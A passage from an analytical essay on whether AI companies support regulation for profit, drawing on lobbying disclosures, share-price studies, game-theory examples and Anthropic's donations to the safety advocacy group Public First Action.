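An open model loses the exemption when it counts as a systemic risk. The threshold for this, 10^25 training operations, was reportedly a compromise between demands for 10^24 and 10^26 from the European Parliament and the European Commission, so their bargaining decided which open developers would lose the exemption.

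Opponents of California's SB 1047 made a claim that is hard to reconcile with regulatory capture. CalChamber Alert's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) publicised an analysis by Encina Advisors, which predicted that substantial parts of the state's AI industry would close or leave and that start-ups and established companies alike would face uncertainty about liability. The California Chamber of Commerce led the coalition against the bill, so it had reason to promote alarming findings. But if Encina was right, established companies would have gained only if the bill had hurt their smaller rivals much more, which Encina did not claim.

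### Auditors, evaluators and insurers

Accounts of bootleggers in AI usually leave out the businesses that sell compliance. Auditors earn fees when a law requires audits, whether or not any AI company gains. Demand for them is growing. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, an Illinois law will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and California will designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks. SB 1047 would have required the largest developers to hire a third-party auditor every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill but Leaves the Door Open*. Six technology companies also promised outside audits in a voluntary accord they signed at the White House in September 2026.

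Audits of frontier models would be a small business at first. If eight companies each had three new models audited a year, at $1 million per model, auditors would take in $24 million. By comparison, Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

Consultants would earn far more from rules for ordinary businesses than from rules for frontier labs, so they have a much stronger commercial reason to support a broad law. If every business that might need a risk assessment under California's privacy law hired a consultant at the price Rinehart gives, consultants would earn about $930 million.

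An evaluator can play both of Yandle's roles by warning the public about dangerous AI while selling the tests that a law requires. The evaluator's income would come from the rule itself, unlike the salaries and grants that Andreessen objected to. California's power to designate verifiers could also protect the first organisations it approves from later competitors, much as a licence can protect an AI company. Evaluators also take on risk, since missing a danger could ruin their reputation or lead to legal action against them.

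Insurers would gain if a law required AI companies to buy the cover that some insurers already offer. They could lose heavily under strict liability if one faulty model harmed thousands of customers, because they would have to pay all the claims at once.

### What lobbying disclosures reveal

Between April and June 2026, Meta spent nearly $6 million on federal lobbying, Alphabet (Google's parent) $5.3 million and Microsoft about $3 million, according to Issue One, which campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics. Anthropic spent $1.97 million, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million. Together, Meta and Alphabet spent more than three times as much as Anthropic and OpenAI, the two labs that critics most often accuse of seeking regulation.

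AI labs are catching up with Big Tech in lobbying spending. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI spent $1 million, both records at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the third quarter they spent $2.11 million and $1.53 million, while Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any Big Tech company, as Gold (2026) reports in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among its main lobbying topics.

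Nvidia's lobbying spending grew fastest, from $640,000 in 2024 to either $4.9 million (the newsletter article *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*) or $6 million (Infobae) in 2025. The newsletter article also lists 2025 spending of $17.89 million for Amazon, $13.1 million for Alphabet and $9.36 million for Microsoft. It counts the reversal of a White House ban on advanced chip sales to China among the rewards that big spenders received. However, the companies that spent most also had the most business before the government, so one cannot conclude from the totals that lobbying caused the reversal.

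The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) investigation *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The article also notes that company positions vary and that some favour more oversight. Lobbying filings cannot settle the disagreement, because they list subjects but not which side a company took. Rising spending does not show that companies want rules either. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harm, and a company would hire more lobbyists whether it supported or opposed those bills.

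The totals are also inexact. POGO puts the combined third-quarter spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, but the amounts in their filings add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia reporting under the tax code's definition of lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic used the definition in the lobbying law.

### What share prices reveal

Share prices offer a way to test whether investors think a rule will help a company. Researchers compare what a share did after an announcement with what they would have expected from the rest of the market:

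abnormal return = actual return − expected return

If investors believe a rule will shelter established companies, those companies should have positive abnormal returns when the news breaks. This test works only for listed companies and only when the news surprises investors.

Economists have studied export controls most thoroughly. *The Anatomy of Export Controls* (2024), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog Liberty Street Economics, follows American companies after the government restricted sales to one of their Chinese customers. Over the next 20 days, their cumulative abnormal returns were −2.5%, a loss of $130 billion in market value. Their revenue, profitability, bank credit and employment also fell.

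These suppliers also became 50% to 75% more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including those the U.S. government had not targeted. In the longer report behind the post, Crosignani, Silva and colleagues found no evidence that the suppliers replaced the lost business at home or in friendly countries. The Chinese customers bought more from local suppliers and from foreign ones outside the controls, so the American suppliers' competitors abroad were among the companies that gained.

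The sample covers telecommunications and other electronics as well as AI chips, so the 2.5% is not an estimate for Nvidia. *Collateral Damage*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also relies on the New York Fed's work as the only prominent study of its kind, so it does not independently confirm the result. Business Insider reported that Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 6% on the day of new chip rules in October 2023, then recovered to a loss of about 3.5%. One day's price movement is weaker evidence, but it is in the same direction.

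Research on the EU's AI Act better supports the idea that rules can favour companies already in a market. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, examines share prices around the Commission's first proposal in April 2021. Companies that combined a deeper presence in the EU with faster hiring for AI jobs earned higher returns, and the effect was stronger for those with earlier compliance experience. Such companies later earned a larger share of their revenue in the EU when their peers had less of a presence there. The paper calls this advantage "jurisdictional capital".

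Company size and lobbying did not explain the effect. The rule appears to have rewarded experience with European regulation, which a medium-sized company may have more of than a giant newcomer. The result is also relative, so a company that did better than its peers may still have been hurt by the rule. The proposal came before ChatGPT and before the Act had rules for general-purpose models, so the study cannot show whether OpenAI or Google gained from those rules.

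When a government stops people from using a product, its customers may lose as well as its maker. Italy banned ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and during the ban Italian companies more exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7%, according to a study described in Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*. In *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, Shen (2025) used transcripts of companies' calls with analysts and found that uncertainty about AI regulation exposes companies to more political risk and raises the return investors expect. For a given future profit, a higher expected return means a lower share price.

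Nobody appears to have published a study of how Newsom's veto of SB 1047 affected share prices, and it would have been difficult to do well. OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed companies in 2024, the veto came on a Sunday, when the stock market was closed, and for Google or Meta the cost of complying was tiny compared with the company's value. AI policy news also tends to arrive together, which makes it hard to tie a price movement to any one event. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) finds peaks in AI-risk coverage around the EU's law, American executive orders, state legislation and companies' voluntary commitments.

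### Whether the gains could last

A rule creates a lasting rent only if few companies sell the product and newcomers cannot easily enter. The R Street Institute's figures on prices and market leadership suggest that the market for AI models does not meet these conditions. But companies that take turns having the best model may still have unequal sales.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of sales and adding the results. Six companies with equal shares would score about 1,670. If one had 40% and the other five had 12% each, the score would be 2,320. American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so a market with six companies may or may not qualify, depending on their shares. R Street does not give the data on AI model sales needed to settle the question.

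Foreign and open-weight models that a rule does not cover could also reduce any extra profit that companies gain from the rule, which is a reason to look for bootleggers in disputes over Chinese models as well as over safety bills.

The markets for chips and cloud computing look more concentrated than the market for AI models, because a newcomer needs years of engineering or data centres worth billions of dollars. Companies in those markets can earn high profits without new rules. Nvidia's experience in China shows how quickly governments can destroy a dominant position.

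### Gains and losses by type of business

Only the entry on chipmakers' losses from export controls is based on a measured effect. The others are based on companies' stated positions, the terms of laws, or reasoning about who would pay and who would sell more.

| Business | Licence before release | Compulsory audits | Limits on open-weight release | Chip export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs selling closed models | Unclear: fewer newcomers, but the government suspended Anthropic's models in June 2026 | Unclear: low cost for them, but trade groups opposed audits in SB 53 | Gain: fewer free substitutes | Gain: Chinese rivals find chips harder to get |
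| Meta | Loss: Zuckerberg opposed a national regulator | Unclear: low cost, no evident advantage | Loss: it has published models | Unclear: more chips at home, no measured benefit |
| Cloud providers | Unclear: stakes in labs, but fewer small customers | Unclear: little direct effect | Unclear: stakes in closed labs, but they also host open models | Gain: major providers backed priority for American buyers |
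| Chipmakers | Loss: fewer companies training models | Unclear: little direct effect | Loss: fewer people running their own models | Loss: affected suppliers' shares fell 2.5% |
| Open-weight developers and start-ups | Loss, unless the law exempts them | Unclear: thresholds exempt most, but not an open developer above them | Loss: no release, or no free model to build on | Unclear: American firms may find chips easier to buy, Chinese ones harder |
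| Auditors, evaluators and insurers | Gain, if the licence requires outside tests | Gain: Illinois will require developers to hire auditors | Unclear: possibly more testing, but fewer models to test | Unclear: no direct link |

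## Other reasons a company may ask for rules

In Yandle's model, a company supports a rule because it expects to profit from it. But a company may have other reasons for supporting a rule, whether it stands to gain or lose. Each of these reasons leads to slightly different predictions about which rules a company will back and when it will stop.

### Why company support needs explaining

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether few or many people pay for them and whether few or many benefit. Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* gives an example of each type. The last column below adds an AI policy example for each.

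| Who pays | Who benefits | Wilson's name | Example | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a few | a few | interest group politics | telecommunications | the GAIN AI Act, with chipmakers against cloud providers |
| a few | many | entrepreneurial politics | closing loopholes | California's SB 53 |
| many | a few | client politics | river and harbour projects | a licence that lets a few labs raise prices |
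| many | many | majoritarian politics | welfare increases | safety research at public expense |

Many AI safety bills would count as entrepreneurial in Wilson's scheme. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on a handful of companies, while any safety it brings is spread over the whole public. The companies have a strong reason to fight such a bill, and ordinary citizens have little reason to defend it. In Wilson's account, these rules pass when a politician or campaigner arouses the public, often after a scandal, as Upton Sinclair did with the meatpackers. They can pass without any business wanting them, which contradicts Yandle's claim that "it takes both" Baptists and bootleggers.

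Regulated industries have often responded by disputing the danger. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries promoted biased science and insisted that there was not yet enough evidence to act. AI companies that warn of danger and ask for rules are behaving differently. Yandle would suspect that customers will pay for the rules through higher prices, so that a bill that looks entrepreneurial is really a client bill. But a company could also have a reason to support a bill that does cost it money.

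Interviews with policy specialists suggest some possible reasons. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 about the industry's influence on American policy. They spoke to a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the answers about companies' motives are informed guesses.

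The experts mentioned companies that wanted to look good, keep regulation light, or have stable rules. The idea that companies use AI policy against competitors came up in only three interviews, and two of those experts doubted it. One said that AI developers had no position to protect because their products were not yet commercially successful. That reason has weakened since 2024, because OpenAI and Anthropic now have large businesses to defend. The other thought that barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars.

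### A milder law, or a single one

A company may support a mild law to avoid a strict one. It would rather have no law at all, whereas a bootlegger would rather have the law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company expects a profit of $100 million with no law, $95 million under a mild law and $70 million under a strict one. If the mild bill fails and the strict one then has a probability p of passing, the company's expected profit is:

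100 − 30p

That falls below $95 million once p is greater than one in six, which gives the company good reason to campaign for a law that will cost it $5 million. If the strict bill fails, the company should lose interest in the mild one, while a bootlegger would keep lobbying for it.

The law professor Aram Gavoor, quoted in City Journal, argues that an industry that regulates itself effectively faces less threat of outside regulation. He adds that writing the industry's own rules into law can support federal preemption where state rules conflict or become excessive.

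A company may also want a single national law to replace many state laws, which in one respect conflicts with the bootlegger's interest. Suppose ten states each pass a different safety law, and each law costs every company $2 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, and one with $50 million would spend 40%. A national law that costs as much as one state law would cut those shares to 0.01% and 4%. The small company would save far more relative to its revenue, so a company that wanted to burden small rivals should prefer separate state laws. The argument is weaker in practice because the main state laws exempt most small companies, and one safety plan might satisfy several states.

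A company may also want a national law because it expects the law to be weaker than the state laws it would replace. To show that it wants only uniformity, the company would have to accept a federal standard that is as strict as the strictest state's and exempts small rivals.

### Precautions that no company can afford alone

Some companies say they would like to be more careful but would lose too much business to less careful rivals. To see how this could be true, suppose two labs are about to release competing models that will bring in $100 million between them. Each lab can spend $10 million on extra testing or rush its model out. If both do the same, each gets $50 million. If only one rushes, it gets $70 million and the other gets $30 million.

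Rushing also raises the risk of an accident that would turn the public against AI and hurt both labs. Let each lab that rushes add an expected loss of $15 million to both labs. Their profits in millions of dollars are then:

| | Lab B tests | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A tests** | A 40, B 40 | A 5, B 55 |
| **Lab A rushes** | A 55, B 5 | A 20, B 20 |

If B tests, A makes $55 million by rushing and $40 million by testing. If B rushes, A makes $20 million by rushing and $5 million by testing. A therefore makes more by rushing whatever B does, and the same holds for B. They end up with $20 million each, although each would have made $40 million if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

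A promise to test won't solve the problem, because each lab would profit from breaking it. A rule that fined a lab more than $15 million for skipping the tests would make testing the better choice in every case. Each lab would gain $20 million from a rule that restrained them both, without taking customers from the other. A bootlegger, by contrast, gains by taking sales from its rivals.

The result depends on how much an accident would cost the labs themselves. With these figures, the dilemma exists only if the expected loss from each lab that rushes is between $5 million and $30 million. Below that range, both labs would rather rush, so neither would want the rule. Above it, each lab would test even without the rule. If outsiders would suffer most of the harm, a lab would ask for the rule only if its leaders cared about them.

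The rule also has to cover the company's main rivals. A national law cannot restrain a foreign lab, and governments, like companies, are tempted to relax their safeguards for fear of falling behind. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that dismantling safety oversight will bring security through dominance in AI.

A company could make the precaution argument while risking little. The former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that only their competitors have to spend money. In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) expects the first companies in a market to lobby for standards that favour their own technical approach. Newcomers then have a political reason to copy that approach, and nobody explores the alternatives.

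To tell these companies apart, one could ask whether they support tests they do not yet run, and whether they would let the government pay for small rivals' testing. Such funding would take away the advantage a bootlegger hoped to gain, while a lab that wants everyone to be careful would lose nothing.

### Reputation, lawsuits and bills that will not pass

A company can sometimes benefit from publicly asking for a rule even if the rule is never adopted. One interviewed expert, a grantmaker, said that large companies may back regulation when a competitor is doing something unpopular, as happened with consumer privacy. Wei and colleagues cite press reports that many companies which support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Trade associations make it easier for a company to take different positions in public and in private. A congressional staffer said that these associations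 generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and two European experts said that larger members may have more control over what the associations do. A bootlegger would push for a rule at least as hard in private as in public, since private meetings are where it could influence the clauses.

Safety work can also improve a company's standing with regulators. Yew and Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies present techniques such as encryption and alignment methods as answers to public concerns, but that these techniques also give the companies influence over the law.

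A company that fears lawsuits will want a law that sets out what a careful developer must do and makes compliance a defence in court after an accident. It has no objection if small competitors can use the same defence cheaply, whereas a bootlegger would want the defence to depend on something expensive, such as an audit that its rivals cannot afford.

Companies can also ask for laws that they do not expect to pass. This lets them appear responsible without facing new rules, as long as they ask for something broad, like a new agency, and don't commit to a particular bill. If a bill does have the votes, a company that was counting on its failure will start objecting to it, while a bootlegger will spend more to get it passed. Some people read OpenAI's conduct in 2023 this way, because it asked the Senate for licensing while lobbying to soften Europe's AI law. But a company can sincerely want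 one law and dislike another, so a single case is weak evidence.

### Real alarm

Companies that ask for safety rules usually say they are worried about the technology, and some of the experts were willing to believe them. One policy analyst thought some companies could be fully committed to prioritizing public health and safety. A think tank leader agreed that some support is sincere, but warned that companies with more selfish goals can co-opt it.

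A company would give the clearest evidence of alarm by supporting a rule that binds only itself, since such a rule cannot take customers from its rivals. Supporting a law with a high threshold comes fairly close, because the company accepts duties that smaller competitors don't have. But this is weak evidence when the duties are cheap. In the earlier invented example, compliance cost the large company 0.05% of its revenue, which it might gladly pay for good publicity. Supporting a rule that delayed the company's own best-selling model while competitors' models stayed on sale would be much more convincing.

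A company that refused to support such a rule could still be sincerely alarmed. In the payoff table, a lab that tests alone makes only $5 million and still faces the risk its rival creates, so a frightened chief executive could reasonably insist that the rule apply to everyone.

A company could also ask for rules because its staff are alarmed about AI, even if its leaders are not. AI researchers are scarce, and a company that depends on them may support rules to keep them from leaving. In that case, support for rules should vary with the opinions of a company's researchers rather than with its market position.

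### Payments under threat

The legal scholar Fred McChesney focused on what politicians want rather than what companies want. He first set out his theory of "rent extraction" in *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation* and developed it in his 1997 book *Money for Nothing*. In rent extraction, a politician threatens a costly rule, and the industry pays to avoid it. Virginia Institute's *Money for Nothing*, an article about the book, compares this to extortion and ordinary lobbying for favours to bribery. *A Personal Reflection on Fred McChesney* (MacLeod, 2017) explains that the politician can collect the money without enacting anything.

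McChesney did not think that this explained all political money. According to a review published by the Independent Institute, he meant his model to supplement theories in which companies seek favours, which tend to treat politicians as passive brokers. But he wrote for the Independent Institute that much of what looks like a company buying a favour is a company paying to avoid a special cost.

If the theory is right, profitable threats will return. McCaffery and Cohen, a law professor and an economist, give the example of the American estate tax, whose repeal Congress took up repeatedly over two decades without settling the matter. They argue that Congress helps to set up small groups with a lot at stake, whereas theories of interest groups usually assume that such groups form on their own.

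AI companies are plausible targets. McChesney, quoted in *The Petty Larceny of the Police Power* (Sidak, 1998), argues that politicians look for wealth that is hard to move, because they can demand a share of it. An AI company can move its researchers or copy a model to another country, but it cannot move a data centre. The suspension of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 also showed that the government could carry out a threat.

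McChesney's theory explains rising lobbying spending better than it explains public requests for rules, because a threatened company would normally pay to have the threat withdrawn. It might still ask for a clear statute if it thought settled law would give officials less to threaten it with. One sign of extraction would be spending that rises when a hostile bill appears, falls when the bill dies and rises again when it is reintroduced, whereas a bootlegger's spending should follow the bills it wants.

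### Lobbying and agenda-setting

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, the opposite of Andreessen's complaint. Most also thought AI companies had not yet captured American policy. The study counts influence as capture only if the resulting policy harms the public interest.

They showed the interviewees a list of channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy:

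| Channel | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Control of information about AI systems | 9 |
| The status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Advocacy means dealing directly with officials, at private meetings, dinners or panels. Agenda-setting happens earlier and influences which problems officials notice and which remedies they consider. The experts' examples included claims that regulation would make the United States lose an arms race with China, and workshops where companies explain what the main risks are. A company can also publish its own safety policy, as Anthropic did in 2023, which may then become the starting point for legislation. One expert said companies prefer to argue over technical details, where officials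 are at a disadvantage.

The two channels overlap, since a company can raise a new problem at the same dinner where it discusses a bill. The difference between 15 interviews and 13 is too small to rank the channels, and the sample was not random. Lobbying produces records, while no register lists the problems that a company persuaded officials to worry about. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023.

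News coverage also makes influence over ideas look more common than lobbying. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, drew up a list of 27 techniques of regulatory capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles published around major events in AI policy. Influence over public discussion appeared in 55 of the articles, and the most common argument was that regulation stifles innovation. Lobbying appeared in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles from a systematic search, but in 40% of the other 25, which came from a collection made by the team's own experts and were used to test the list.

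These figures measure what reporters wrote about, and private lobbying is harder to report on than a speech. They also depend on a broad definition of capture that counts exaggerating what AI can do as a technique. Two people coded each article independently, and in 35 articles they did not agree on any technique until they had discussed it. Birhane and colleagues call the work descriptive and do not claim to measure how much capture occurs.

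Written comments to federal agencies show more directly what companies tell officials. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested the theory that companies win by supplying more technical evidence than anyone else. They used AI models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses. Trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many as businesses, and relied more on legal and government documents than their members did.

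The result is evidence against one kind of capture through one channel. Tran and colleagues removed reports attached to comments, so they may have missed some of the companies' technical evidence, and a company may rely on its own authority without citing anyone. Officials also may not act on the comments they cite. In a study of 854 federal rules that Tran and colleagues discuss, about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text.

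## Money, staff and coordination between advocates and companies

A company that comments on a proposed rule has to sign its own name, so it may do better to pay somebody with a better reputation to make the case. Smith and Yandle call this the cooperative pattern. Shogren (1990) used a mathematical model in *The optimal subsidization of Baptists by bootleggers* and found that profit-seekers do best by paying some subsidy unless a certain set of conditions holds. The subsidy also creates a "moral smoke screen", because observers can hardly tell how much of the lobbying is for profit and how much is for the public good. Shogren therefore thought that existing estimates might understate profit-seeking in regulation.

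### A simplified contest

The contest below is much simpler than Shogren's model, and the numbers are invented. A company would gain V if a rule passed. Advocates who want the rule have b to spend, opponents spend o, and the company chooses a subsidy, s, for the advocates. Suppose that the rule's chance of passing equals its supporters' share of all the money spent:

chance of passing = (b + s) ÷ (b + s + o)

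company's expected gain = V × (b + s) ÷ (b + s + o) − s

One more dollar of subsidy raises the expected prize by oV ÷ (b + s + o)². The company should keep giving until that figure falls to one dollar, which happens when the supporters' total is:

b + s = √(oV) − o

If V is $100 million and o is $16 million, the best total is 40 − 16, or $24 million. If the advocates had no money of their own, the company would give them all $24 million and expect to gain $36 million. If they already had $10 million, it would give them $14 million and expect to gain $46 million. If they already had $24 million, it would give them nothing and expect to gain $60 million.

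In all three cases the supporters spend $24 million and the rule has a 60% chance of passing, so nobody could tell from the campaign alone who paid for it. The company gains most when it pays nothing, so a company with no financial links to advocates may still profit from their work. A company has a commercial reason to subsidise advocates only when they are short of money.

Real opponents might respond to a subsidy by spending more, and advocates might lose credibility if the public learned who was funding them. Either would make the subsidy less attractive.

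### Anthropic and Public First Action

Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action are the largest known payments from a frontier lab to a group that campaigns for AI safety rules. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded the non-profit. It has three linked super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they act independently of the candidates. One supports Republicans, one Democrats and one both.

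In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift and listed the policies it hoped to promote: transparency about frontier models, a strong federal framework, export controls on AI chips, and rules aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks. It said these policies were not for its own benefit. It also denied wanting to hold back smaller developers, saying transparency rules should apply only to companies building the most powerful models. In July Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and said neither gift could be used to influence an election.

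Most of the press had assumed that the first gift could be spent on elections. Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* presented it as help for advocates in their fight against Leading the Future, a super PAC that favours lighter regulation. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic disclosed the restriction only when the newsletter asked whether the gift complied with a law against political contributions by government contractors. That law may explain the restriction. Transformer also argues that the misunderstanding helped Public First Action, because a group that appears well funded attracts other donors and reassures politicians.

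A donation that is restricted to other purposes can still let a non-profit spend more of its remaining money on elections. American tax rules bar a non-profit like Public First Action from making campaign politics its primary activity, which is usually interpreted to mean that campaigns must take up less than half of its spending. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the group had raised over $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million from Anthropic. If all of that belonged to the non-profit, the other donors' $60 million alone would have allowed just under $30 million of election spending. Adding Anthropic's $40 million for public education raises the total to $100 million and the limit to just under $50 million.

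Many Anthropic employees personally give to candidates and super PACs. The table lists company and staff gifts, along with the non-profit's transfers to its super PACs.

| Date | From | To | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 to April 2026 | Public First Action | its super PACs | $7.55 million in seven transfers |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million |
| by the end of March 2026 | Anthropic employees | candidates' own campaigns | over $880,000 |
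| May 2026 | Dario Amodei | Public First super PAC | $1 million |
| April to June 2026 | other Anthropic employees | mostly the same super PAC | $2.15 million |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million |

The data on the transfers come from Citation Needed's tracker of election filings. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reports Amodei's gift, and Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* gives the figure for his colleagues. The super PAC raised about $3.4 million that quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), so people at Anthropic supplied roughly nine tenths of it.

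The staff gifts from that quarter were a much smaller part of the whole campaign. The Public First network says it spent more than $63 million on the midterm elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the gifts equal about 5% of the $63 million. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates the network backed won.

Anthropic also has a conventional corporate PAC, AnthroPAC, which can give money directly to candidates. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that employees fund it voluntarily and can each legally give up to $5,000 a year. It had raised about $119,000 by May.

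### Staff, investors and shared projects

The staff donations show how closely the two worlds overlap. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counted 302 gifts from Anthropic employees to campaigns by the end of March 2026, averaging over $12,500 per donor, which implies about 70 donors. Their favourite candidates were Alex Bores, the main author of New York's RAISE Act, who received $186,000, and Scott Wiener, who led the work on California's SB 53 and received more than $110,000. Both also received money from people at AI safety organisations such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, and at Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder of AI safety work. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main donor.)

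Some of these people have worked on both sides. Jan Leike did safety research at Google DeepMind and OpenAI before joining Anthropic, and left OpenAI complaining that it put "shiny products" ahead of safety. He has given more than $24,000 to campaigns and has also given to Public First's super PACs. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, and joined Anthropic in 2025. Paul Christiano went the other way, leaving OpenAI to found the Alignment Research Center.

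Several funders of safety work also have a financial interest in an AI lab. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded research on AI risk, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, also invested in that round.

Employees may soon become larger funders than either of them. Leicht, in *The Flood*, expects many staff at frontier labs to become very rich when their companies go public and to spend some of the money on AI politics. He notes that only a handful of Washington groups are ready to receive it. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, reports a pledge that could be far larger. If the company is worth about $1 trillion, 5% is $50 billion, and a thousandth of that would exceed everything Anthropic has given Public First Action. The pledge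 doesn't commit the fund to spending anything on advocacy.

Companies and advocates have also set up projects together. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The companies and charitable donors, including Tallinn, contributed over $10 million. The fund pays for research on testing models, so it is weak evidence of a lobbying alliance. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, announced a joint California ballot proposal on children's use of chatbots, replacing their rival proposals. This is closer to the cooperative pattern, because the two had to agree on the clauses.

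### Money from outside the labs

By the end of June 2026, about three quarters of Public First Action's money had come from donors other than Anthropic. Anthropic's July gift raised its share to at most 40%. By contrast, in the 2008 fight over legal alcohol sales in Sharp County, Arkansas, the alcohol trade supplied about 76% of the money raised by opponents of legal sales.

Carson has said that the group's donors also include people elsewhere in the AI industry, among them employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X. The clearest example of a donor from outside the industry is Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000 to one of the super PACs. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* identified him as the largest individual donor named in the filings at that time. He told the newsletter that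 he wanted to counteract the AI industry's political spending, and that Leading the Future had particularly motivated him.

Some organisations refuse certain kinds of company money. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Refusing payment guards against the suspicion that a lab bought METR's findings, but METR still depends on the labs' cooperation to do its work.

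According to the contest, a company should give less as advocates find more money elsewhere. Anthropic doubled its gift three weeks after Public First Action announced that it had raised $80 million, including $20 million in ten days. But the opposition was also well funded, and the prize may have grown. A rough calculation shows how large the prize would need to be. Suppose that the advocates had $60 million of their own, and that the opposition's total was the $54 million that Leading the Future spent on the midterms. Giving $40 million would then be the best choice for a company that valued the rule at:

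V = (60 + 40 + 54)² ÷ 54 ≈ $440 million

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) says that Anthropic is worth close to $1 trillion. A gift of $440 million is about 0.04% of that, and the company could easily expect to gain as much from a rule that sheltered it. But its leaders might value a lower risk of catastrophe at $440 million even if the rule brought no profit, so either motive would produce the same gift.

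### A financed alliance or a shared belief

Anthropic's critics see a financed alliance. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) reports their argument that the company wants to use regulation to hinder competitors, and Amodei's reply that its concern about safety is sincere. The critics' best evidence is that the list of policies includes chip export controls, which hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. In February, Birnbaum reported that one of Public First's super PACs would run advertisements for Senator Pete Ricketts that highlighted his support for those controls. Anthropic's money could not pay for the advertisements, but they promoted a policy that would help its business.

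Anthropic employees who own shares in the company would also gain from a rule that sheltered it, so those who fear AI and donate to a safety campaign have the same mixed motives that Yandle saw in Altman.

The other reading is that people who trained and worked together and read the same arguments came to the same conclusion, and some of them happen to work for labs. Transformer links the scale of the giving partly to effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to direct their money and careers to where they think they will do the most good. Many of its members went into AI because they thought the technology was dangerous, so on this account they held that belief before they owned shares in AI companies.

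OpenAI is a useful comparison because its employees do not seem to donate simply in line with their leaders' interests. The company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, but many of the largest OpenAI donors to campaigns appear to work on safety. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman backed out of giving a second $25 million after strong objections from his own employees.

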